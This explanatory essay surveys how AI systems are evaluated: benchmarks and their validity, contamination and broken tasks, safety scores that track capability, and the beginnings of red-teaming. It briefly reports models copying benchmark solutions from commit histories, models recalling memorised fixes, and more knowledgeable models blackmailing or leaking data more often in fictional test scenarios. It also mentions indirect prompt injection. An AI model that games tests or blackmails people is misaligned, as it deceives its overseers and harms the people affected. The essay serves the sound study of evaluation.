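# Benchmarks, red-teaming, mechanistic interpretability and assurance: what each kind of AI evaluation can and cannot show

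## Four reasons to evaluate an AI system

AI evaluation means gathering evidence about an AI system to inform a decision about it. A company may be choosing between two chatbots, a developer may be deciding whether to release a new model, or a regulator may want to know whether to intervene. The methods look very different from one another. Some are tests that a program scores in minutes. Others involve people spending weeks trying to break the system, researchers studying a network's internal activity, or trials that give only half the participants access to the AI.

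Using the word "evaluation" for different purposes causes confusion. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, point out that the European Union's AI Act uses it in one article for measuring a model's capabilities and in another for finding and reducing its risks. They add that regulators and businesses both use the term "capability evaluations", although regulators want to know whether a system is safe to deploy and businesses want to know whether it can take over a particular job.

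People evaluate AI systems for at least four reasons: to compare systems and improve their scores, to find ways they fail, to explain how they work internally, and to justify the claim that they are safe enough for a given use. Evidence that is sufficient for one purpose may be irrelevant to another.

### Models, systems and tendencies

A hypothetical AI pharmacy assistant answers 20,000 patient questions a day about doses, and a pharmacist is available to check flagged answers. The *model* is the trained network that writes the answers. The *system* is the model plus its instructions, tools and filters, the patients who use it and the pharmacist who checks it. If the model gets a dose wrong and the pharmacist catches the mistake, only the model has failed. The system can also fail when the model gives the right dose, for example if the patient reads "weekly" as "daily".

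European rules show how hard it is to separate a model from the system built around it. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose AI a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (in the Future of Life Institute's copy) applies to providers of models and expressly excludes systems. Yet providers who follow it are expected to consider the system architecture, other software the model may be built into, and the computing power available when it runs, because all of these change the model's effects.

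A second distinction, independent of the first, is between a model's *capability*, which is what it can do when pushed, and its *propensity*, which is what it tends to do unprompted. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in much the same words in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. The pharmacy model might be able to calculate a child's dose from the child's weight but still tend to guess when a parent forgets to mention the weight, and improving its arithmetic would not fix that tendency.

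Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn the distinction into mathematics. They start from item response theory, a body of statistics for inferring ability from test answers. For a capability, the chance of success on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance rises, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and extra ability never hurts. Propensities don't behave like this. Offer an agent 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a 50% chance, or 500 dollars with a 1% chance. The middle option is worth most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5). A reckless agent goes for the 500, a timid one takes the sure 10, and both do badly. So the single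 difficulty gives way to a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and two curves multiply to make a hill:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that success is certain in the middle of the band. The full version also makes the slopes steeper for narrow bands, to keep the chance of success near one half at each limit. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the last factor becomes 1, which leaves the capability formula. On this account, a capability is the special case in which having more never lowers the chance of success.

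The model has some predictive value. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prompted six families of language models towards one end or the other of four tendencies, including risk aversion and answering without knowing. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capabilities and tendencies together predicted it better than either alone. But because the prompts induced these tendencies, the results are better evidence that the method can detect induced tendencies than that it can detect ones nobody induced.

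Romero and colleagues have since extended the approach to 28 propensities. One language model wrote the test items, and another judged, blind, which band each item called for. On a seven-level scale, the judge matched both limits of the intended band exactly for 30.5% of 8,374 items and came within one level on both for 83.2%. These results check the test items but do not yet measure any AI system. Propensity measurement is newer than capability scoring, so its numbers will probably be rougher.

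The distinction nevertheless appears in regulation. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that the EU Code calls for developers to look beyond capabilities to propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate (present falsehoods as fact), and to "affordances", roughly what a model's surroundings allow it to do.

### The four goals

| Goal | Question | Result | Who usually wants it | Decision it serves |
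|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare and improve | Which system does better on these tasks, and did the last change help? | A score | Developers, buyers, people tracking the field | Which model to use, which change to keep |
| Find failures | What makes it go wrong? | A reproduced failure | Security and safety teams | What to fix or block |
| Explain | What happens inside the network to produce this behaviour? | An explanation | Researchers, developers chasing the cause of a fault | Where to intervene, what to test next |
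| Justify | Is it safe enough for this use, in this setting? | A justified claim | Deployers, regulators, whoever signs off | Whether to release it or keep it running |

Each goal has a customary method. Evaluators compare systems using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They search for failures by *red-teaming*, in which people or programs act as adversaries. They try to explain a network's behaviour through *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of its internal representations and computations. *Assurance* is justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, and evaluators seeking it draw on whatever evidence the other three methods can supply.

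Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that some conflicts between the purposes of evaluation are fundamental, so one test can't serve them all. Developers use certain benchmarks for hill-climbing, which means changing a model step by step and keeping whatever raises the score. Such a benchmark helps them choose the next change, but a high score is then weak evidence that the finished model has the capability being tested, because the developers have in effect trained the model for the test. An auditor may have to keep the questions secret so that developers can't prepare for them, but then the public and policymakers can't inspect them either.

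### Other ways to divide the field

Burden and colleagues made the broadest attempt at a map. They collected more than 125 papers and annotated each one for its goals, its methods and the research culture it came from. Six clusters, which they call paradigms, came out:

- Benchmarking, with 57% of the papers, gives every system the same tasks and compares the totals.
- Exploratory work (14%) starts from a hunch about how systems behave and designs tasks to confirm or refute it.
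- Construct-oriented work (12%) infers an underlying trait, such as arithmetic ability, from the pattern of answers, often with tools from psychology.
- "Evals" (10%) look for unsafe behaviour, often the worst case, and often by red-teaming.
- Test, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV (7.9%), comes from software verification and seeks guarantees or bounds on behaviour, mostly for self-driving cars and other systems that act in an environment.
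- Real-world impact studies (3.2%) measure what changes when people actually use a system.

A few papers count twice. Burden and colleagues wanted a representative sample rather than a complete one, and they concede that it may overrepresent benchmarking, so the 57% roughly indicates where the effort goes.

Burden and colleagues also sorted the papers by three motives: comparison, understanding and assurance. These roughly match three of the four goals in the table. The fourth, finding failures, is not a separate motive in their scheme because red-teaming sits inside "evals" and serves assurance or understanding. There is a decent case for separating it, based mainly on their own warning that failing to find flaws does not show that a system is safe. A red team achieves its aim when it reproduces a dangerous failure, but if it finds nothing, someone still has to make the case for assurance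 from how hard the team looked.

The other mismatch concerns understanding. Burden and colleagues define evaluation as measuring and anticipating the *behavioural* properties of AI systems and their effects on society, so they leave out interpretability. They have in mind understanding gained from outside the network, such as the discovery of the "reversal curse". Researchers established by asking models questions that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Burden and colleagues grant that knowing a network's inner workings may help to anticipate its behaviour. Interpretability counts as evaluation if the term covers any procedure that gathers evidence for a decision, though how much it adds to testing is a separate question.

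*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) is a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit in Washington. It lists four goals of assessment: to inform people about a system's characteristics and risks, to evaluate whether the system or its safeguards are adequate, to communicate the results, and to change what organisations do. The fourth goal includes outcomes that a technical list would miss, such as keeping a product off the market or laying the groundwork for a lawsuit. Comparing models with their peers and looking for unforeseen harms both fall under "inform", while a claim of safety falls partly under "evaluate" and partly under "communicate".

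Bogen then adds two scales, one for how open-ended the inquiry is and one for how independent the assessor is of the company being assessed. The four-goal table leaves out independence, which matters because most people would rightly give different weight to a developer's claim that its product is safe and the same claim from an outsider, even though both are the same type of result.

CSET's explainer on safety evaluations divides them differently, separating tests of a model's outputs ("is the model capable?") from tests of what happens when people use it ("is the model useful?", in particular to someone malicious). Benchmarks are in the first group. The second, contextual group includes red-teaming and uplift studies, which compare how people manage a task with and without the AI. The distinction is useful because testing a model alone cannot show everything that affects people's success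 with it. CSET cites a study of biological attack planning in which differences in participants' expertise affected their success more than access to a language model did.

Red-teaming doesn't fit neatly on the contextual side, though. CSET's own earlier explainer describes semi-automated red-teaming, in which one language model attacks another and there may be no human user. The same explainer divides evaluation by use (choosing a model for a task, following the field's progress, managing risk) and sorts the methods into benchmarks, red-teaming, custom risk studies and tests for specific tasks.

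Specialists also disagree about where red-teaming belongs. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), citing the US cybersecurity agency CISA, treats it as a subset of TEVV, whereas Burden and colleagues treat the two as separate paradigms. The meaning of "uplift" varies too. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance from access to AI, Britain's AI Safety Institute used it for help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists eight possible objectives for an evaluation, "among others".

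The four-way division is one of several ways to classify evaluations. It is useful because it sorts them by the kind of result they produce, which makes it easier to ask what would count as proof. Uplift trials fit it less well, since they can serve comparison or assurance depending on who commissions them.

### One method, several goals

A method used for one goal can end up serving another. Suppose a red team writes 500 prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice. While the team is improvising, it is searching for failures. Once someone fixes the list of prompts, adds a scoring rule and runs it on ten chatbots, the list is a benchmark. Many such benchmarks now exist. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) catalogues benchmarks on topics including indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material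 that an AI agent will read.

The standard of proof and the choice of testers both depend on the purpose of the evaluation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", in which a single example of bad behaviour is valuable even if nobody counts how often it occurs. A claim that one system is safer than another because fewer attacks succeeded requires at least a precise statement of what each success rate estimates and a reason to think the two are comparable. Bogen advises that a search for unknown harms needs a broad mix of testers with free rein, while a check on a known safeguard may do better with specialists and a fixed protocol.

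The same benchmark can also be used for different purposes. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that non-experts answer badly even with time to search the internet. CSET's earlier explainer presents it as a measure of general progress, while its explainer on safety presents it as a way to test what chatbots know about chemistry and biology. A rise in the score is good news if it shows general progress, but may be a warning if it shows that chatbots know more about chemistry and biology. Whether the score supports either interpretation depends on its construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what people say it measures.

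Results from one kind of evaluation can likewise be used in another. A developer may cite a red-team finding and the repair that followed in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. This is legitimate as long as the developer claims no more than the finding supports. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) puts benchmarks and red-teaming on a common scale by calculating how much a result from either should change our beliefs.

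At the hypothetical pharmacy, the four goals would probably belong to four different people. The manager choosing a supplier wants to know which available model most often gives the correct dose on the same list of questions, and whether rewording the instructions improves its accuracy. A security tester looks for anything a patient could type, by accident or on purpose, that would make the model give a dangerous dose without triggering a flag. A researcher wants to know what happens inside the model when it names a dose, such as whether it uses the patient's age and weight or reproduces the figure that most often appears beside the drug's name. The chief pharmacist, who has to sign off, wants to know whether the whole arrangement, including the colleague who checks flagged answers, is safe enough to offer to patients at 20,000 questions a day.

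## Benchmarks: comparing systems and tracking progress

The manager choosing a model for the hypothetical pharmacy would find it hard to compare the suppliers' own accuracy figures. One supplier may have picked easy questions, and another may have left out every question that its model declined to answer. If the manager gives every model the same 500 dose questions, with the same instructions and marking, any gap between two scores must come from the models or from chance, and statistics can estimate how large a gap chance could produce.

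The same argument applies to a whole field, where hundreds of groups can work on one problem and see which changes help without having to trust one another's accounts. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that most benchmarks are public, so outsiders can rerun them. Benchmark results also show policymakers how well current models do and help researchers see where the gaps are.

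Benchmarking dates from the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted what people now call the "common task" method. The organisers split a body of data in two. Competitors fit their systems to one part, and the organisers report how accurately each system predicts the other part. This tests whether a system does well on more data of the same kind. Researchers now draw much broader conclusions from benchmarks. Kearns observes that they mostly treat a score and an ability as the same thing when reporting results, so they say that a model that does well on maths problems "has" mathematical reasoning.

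### From phenomenon to claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides this inference into four parts. The *phenomenon* is the abstract thing people care about, the *task* is supposed to bring it out, the *metric* turns the answers into a number, and the *claim* is what someone concludes from that number. The paper's worked example is GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and the pharmacy test has the same structure.

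| Link | GSM8K | Pharmacy test | How the link could break at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | Multi-step mathematical reasoning | Giving patients the correct dose | Guidelines disagree about what is correct |
| Task | Short answers to grade-school word problems | 500 written dose questions | Real patients leave out facts that the questions include |
| Metric | Exact match with the stored answer | Exact match with a pharmacist's answer | "Half a gram" fails to match "500 mg" |
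| Claim | The model can reason through problems in several steps | Patients get correct doses from the model | The claim covers situations that the questions don't |

A break in any link lowers the construct validity of the score, however carefully the builders handled the other three.

Bean and colleagues used this scheme to review benchmarks for language models. From 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, they selected 445 that introduced such a benchmark, and 29 experts read and coded them. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined their phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term, as is typical of words like "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one.

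*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* argues that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from a vague background concept to a measuring instrument, without first writing down an exact version of the concept. For example, an exact version of "the correct dose" would be "a dose within the range that the national formulary gives for the patient's age and weight". A pharmacist who has never run a benchmark can read that definition and object that it ignores kidney function.

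Another weakness is how builders choose their questions. Any benchmark is a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. In 12.3% of cases the builders relied solely on easily available data, which statisticians call convenience sampling, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model handles large numbers. A pharmacy test made of old exam questions would have a similar problem, because a question about a child's dose would include the child's weight, which a worried parent might not mention.

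Exact matching was the most common metric (81.3% of benchmarks used it at least in part). Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only about half the papers (53.4%) presented any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

These percentages are rough, because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one link, and it would take a lot of miscoding to reverse that finding. A benchmark with a weakness can still be useful. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be generally valid for grade-school maths, and doubt it only when people treat the result as evidence of "logical reasoning".

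### Hill-climbing and the held-out test

Developers use benchmarks to build systems as well as to compare them. Suppose a supplier has 1,500 dose questions. It trains the model on 500 of them (the training set), uses another 500 to choose between versions (the development set), and leaves the last 500 unused until the end (the held-out test set). The engineers hill-climb on the development set, for example by trying one rewording of the model's instructions after another. This works well, partly because the engineers don't need to know why a change helped.

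The trouble is that every score contains some luck, and hill-climbing selects for luck along with quality. Imagine that the engineers try 20 wordings, and that each of them would in the long run get exactly 96% of such questions right. Their scores on 500 questions will still differ. If the errors of the 20 versions were independent, the best of them would score about 97.6% on average. The engineers would keep that version and believe they had gained 1.6 points, and on the untouched test set it would average 96% again. (In practice all 20 versions answer the same questions, so they share some of their luck and the illusory gain is smaller.)

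So engineers can't certify a system with the same score that they used to guide its design, even if nobody cheats. The held-out set avoids this problem only as long as its results don't influence the design. If the engineers reword the instructions because they dislike the test score, they have turned the test set into a second development set.

A whole field can overfit to a public benchmark. Bean and colleagues point out that when many groups work to improve on the same benchmark, the field keeps the techniques that suit it, even if no model is trained on the questions. They compare this to repeatedly using one validation set.

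### Which differences are real

Suppose the manager's questions really are new to every supplier, and that the leading model gets 480 of 500 right, or 96%. If the questions are a random sample of some larger set, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.96 × 0.04 / 500) ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9 percentage points. A 95% interval is roughly two standard errors either way, which here runs from about 94.3% to 97.7%. To halve the standard error, the manager would need four times as many questions.

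Suppose a rival model gets 470 right, or 94%. If the scores are treated as two separate samples, they differ by 2 points with a standard error of about 1.4, so luck could easily account for the gap. But both models answered the same questions, so the manager can make a more precise comparison by looking only at the questions where one was right and the other wrong. Say there are 18 of these, with the leader right on 14 and the rival right on 4. The standard error of the difference drops to about 0.8 points, and 2 points now looks like a real lead. The added precision comes from testing both models under the same conditions, which was the argument for using benchmarks.

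Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. With the other 84%, readers can't easily tell whether a two-point improvement is real or due to chance.

It is also easy to read too much into an error bar. It accounts for chance in which questions were selected, but not for errors in the answer key, questions the model saw in training, or questions that are more like those in an exam than those asked at a pharmacy counter.

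### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. This makes it hard to compare a new model with an old one, because the two may never have taken a test that was informative about both.

Schools have a related problem when students sit different exams, and they solve it with item response theory, the body of statistics from which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues took their capability formula. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same curve with a whole benchmark in place of a single task:

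expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope. The fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce all the known scores. If models X and Y took one benchmark, and Y and Z took another, the overlap at Y makes X and Z comparable. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks from 1,324 scores, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

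The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the ongoing version. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks that are equally difficult, at 145.4 on the index, but have different slopes. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, the same models should score 25% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near 145.4 more sharply than WeirdML does, but it is of little use for models far above or below that level, while WeirdML works over a much wider range.

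The scale is arbitrary, like a thermometer's. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports every other model relative to those two, with a 90% interval. It warns that an index value means nothing on its own, though the difference between two models' values is meaningful.

All this assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say outright that this is false and adopt it for simplicity, but it holds up better than one might expect. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and the figure was nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as within a category (0.79). The fitted capabilities also correlate with the length of task a model can complete, measured in the time a human would need, which is not part of the index. The R² is 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median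 of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

The differences between models' actual scores and those predicted from the single number are also informative. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different things. Epoch AI calls the leftover dimension "Claudiness" in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

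Kearns has a more basic worry, which is that the common factor behind models' scores may largely reflect size, since larger models do better at almost everything. In his data, from a public leaderboard of open models, the dominant factor looked like a stand-in for the number of parameters. He proposes a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities and those capabilities affect scores, with an allowance for measurement error. It predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than the alternative he tested. The ECI is still useful for tracking progress, since a trend in "whatever makes models better at benchmarks" is worth knowing, but a high index value is poor evidence for any particular skill, such as working out a child's dose.

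### Safety scores that track capability

If one general factor explains most benchmark scores, it may also explain safety scores. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this using the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. They extracted the first principal component, the single weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most, which captured 70.8% of the variance. They used each model's position along this component as its capability score, then computed the rank correlation between capability scores and scores on various safety benchmarks.

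Two tests of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average, so by this measure the two alignment tests were hardly distinct from capability tests. A developer could train a bigger model and advertise its higher alignment score as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

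A safety gain can be real even if it correlates with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. But they argue that if a safety score would have gone up anyway, the increase is no evidence that safety research worked. They also caution that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

The models in that paper are now old, and later work complicates the result. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. How closely R-Judge scores track capability depends on the scoring rule. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had a rank correlation of 0.76 with R-Judge's official metric, but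 only 0.16 with the share of harmless records that models correctly labeled safe.

A worse problem is that the official metric, F1, rewards answering "unsafe" every time. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of records labelled "unsafe" that really are) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 ≈ 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

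Safety benchmarks also rank models differently. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and the worst score on R-Judge for recognizing harmless records as harmless. This may be partly because AgentHarm's main score counts completed steps and ignores refusals, so a model too weak to finish a harmful task gets credit for safety. Models with more knowledge also tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak information (a correlation of −0.44).

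Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark, and their early results show that correlations from a small set of models can be unreliable. Across seven models, they found a strong trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. The claim that safety scores are just capability scores is too strong on this evidence. The relationship between the two varies with the benchmark, the metric and the set of models, so evaluators need to measure it each time.

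In a larger review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined what 210 safety benchmarks cover. In 81% (170), the builders tested only predefined risks, for example with a fixed list of prompts meant to elicit toxic text. Another 33 searched for new instances of known risks, and only two looked for unforeseen ones. This is partly because benchmarks need fixed tasks to make systems comparable, and a fixed list can't include risks nobody thought of. A good result on such a list therefore doesn't show that a system is safe in general. Only 34% of the benchmarks came with a statement of which risks they left out.

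Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks (166) rely mainly or solely on binary outcomes, so their score is a pass rate. At the pharmacy, a dose 5% too high and a dose ten times too high would each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. A pass rate also doesn't show how often each kind of request comes up in real use.

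### Contamination, faulty questions and saturation

Even a well-chosen set of questions can give misleading results. The most familiar cause is contamination, in which the questions or their answers get into a model's training data and the model can then recall what it was supposed to work out. Some questions are also faulty from the start. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of coding ability, had both problems.

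The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given a report and the code and has to write a fix that passes a set of hidden tests. Many of the problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of them, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Usually the hidden tests required a detail that the bug report never mentioned. In one case they required a function named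 `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In other cases the tests covered bugs that the report left out.

That share of the 138 is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model with no inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score much above 84%. The best models were already at 80.9%, which left hardly any room to measure real progress. The audit also looked only at problems that o3 had trouble with, so it was unlikely to find tests so lax that wrong fixes pass.

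Some models had already seen material from the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the report didn't ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning the software release that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem statement word for word, for at least some problems. These results show exposure but don't measure how many points of any model's score came from memory, although OpenAI also reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen.

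OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a panel of engineers counted 249 (34.1%). The faults again included overly strict tests and vague instructions, and this time also tests that accepted incomplete fixes. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, less than five months after making it.

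Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some broken ones, which make up at least 7.7 points of its score. It could have passed them through lax tests, lucky guesses, memory or cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. OpenAI competes on these leaderboards and so has an interest in which of them people trust, but anyone can check the public tasks for the faults it describes.

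Benchmarks written by experts also contain faulty questions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted, nearly all of them unpublished. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which left 338. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores went up across the board, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. One would expect this if wrong answer keys lower every model's score about equally. It suggests that a flawed benchmark can still rank models roughly correctly when its absolute scores are badly off.

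Claude Fable 5, then the leading model, scored 87% on the easier three tiers of the corrected problems and 88% on the hardest, so the repair also showed that the benchmark was much closer to saturation than it had seemed. Security tests have the same problem. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, describes a "crisis in benchmarking" and says that if everyone scores 95%, companies may be training on the test. Harder tests are expensive. The head of one evaluation company told Axios that a proper successor to a popular security benchmark would need unpublished software vulnerabilities, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

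Selective reporting distorts comparisons even when the questions are sound. If a developer runs 30 benchmarks and publishes only the 12 flattering results, its model will look better than a rival's whose results were all published, even if every score is accurate. Kearns cites research that found selective reporting had distorted the rankings on Chatbot Arena. Epoch AI acknowledges that the developer-reported scores in its index may be cherry-picked. It tries to reduce their influence by adding results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which publish results regardless of the outcome.

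### Repairs

Defenders of benchmarks accept most of these criticisms but say the faults can be fixed. The most common proposal is to keep the questions private. OpenAI points to GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. This reduces contamination, but it is expensive and creates new problems of trust. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this, and that Epoch needed permission from OpenAI to disclose the company's involvement. Keeping questions private also means fewer people can spot mistakes, which may be one reason so many of FrontierMath's errors lasted until 2026.

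A different approach is to use questions that nobody has answered yet. Epoch AI has published a set of 68 mathematics problems for which no solution was known as of August 2026, so a model trained before then can't have memorised a solution. As people and models solve the problems, the solutions will leak into training data. Epoch plans to drop any problem solved before a given model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. The error bars will widen as the number of remaining problems falls.

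Audits are getting cheaper because AI models can now read every question, answer and failed attempt, but they still seem to need people. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure was 42% once humans had finished checking. The agent-led review of SWE-bench Pro likewise found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did.

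The cheapest repair is a checklist. Bean and colleagues offer one under eight headings:

- define the phenomenon
- measure that and nothing else
- choose representative questions
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for contamination
- use statistics to compare models
- analyse the errors
- justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it should

They suggest that builders publish the completed list as an appendix and explain why they skipped any item. A checklist can't make a poor benchmark valid, but a buyer who sees that the builders skipped the statistics or never looked for contamination can discount the score accordingly.

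### What a score licenses

Suppose the manager has followed this advice, and the two models have scored 96% and 94% on questions that neither supplier had seen. The manager can now say that the first model does better on questions of this kind, asked and marked in this way, which is enough to choose between them on accuracy.

If the 500 questions were drawn at random from real patients' messages, the manager can also expect the better model to answer between 94% and 98% of similar messages correctly. If they came from a pharmacy exam, the same interval applies only to exam questions, and the manager would need separate evidence that patients ask similar questions.

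The chief pharmacist can't approve the model even on the more generous reading of the score. At 20,000 questions a day, an error rate of 4% means 800 wrong answers a day. The score doesn't show how many of those would be dangerous, or how many the colleague who checks flagged answers would catch. A lethal mistake that never came up in 500 test questions might still come up in 20,000. If the test set had no deliberately misleading questions, the score also doesn't show how the model responds when a patient sends one.

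## Red-teaming: searching for ways a system fails

The manager's 500 questions measured how well the model answers ordinary patients. Someone who wants the pharmacy assistant to approve a dangerous dose will try different messages until one works. If one message in ten million produces the dangerous answer, then at 20,000 messages a day, patients would stumble on it about once every 500 days. A person looking for it could find it much sooner, use it daily and post it online. An average over ordinary messages therefore gives the chief pharmacist a rough idea of how much harm to expect from accidents, but hardly any of how much to expect from people who choose their messages to cause it.

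Red-teaming is the search for such messages before someone hostile finds them. Its defenders also say it yields unusually solid evidence, because a failure that anyone with access can reproduce is hard to dispute, while people can argue at length about whether a benchmark's questions were fair. Kaur quantifies this with the likelihood ratio, which here is how much more probable a result is if the model can produce a certain harmful output than if it can't. If the testing procedure has a probability ε of raising a false alarm, a reproduced failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by 50. A search that finds nothing usually shifts the odds far less.

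In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe how Microsoft's red team plays ordinary users who set off a failure by accident, as well as malicious ones. They think a harmful answer is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it.

### From war games to chatbots

The name "red team" comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began sending red teams against classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do similar work. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up red teams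 with a broader job than breaking into systems, which was to challenge assumptions that everyone in a planning group shared.

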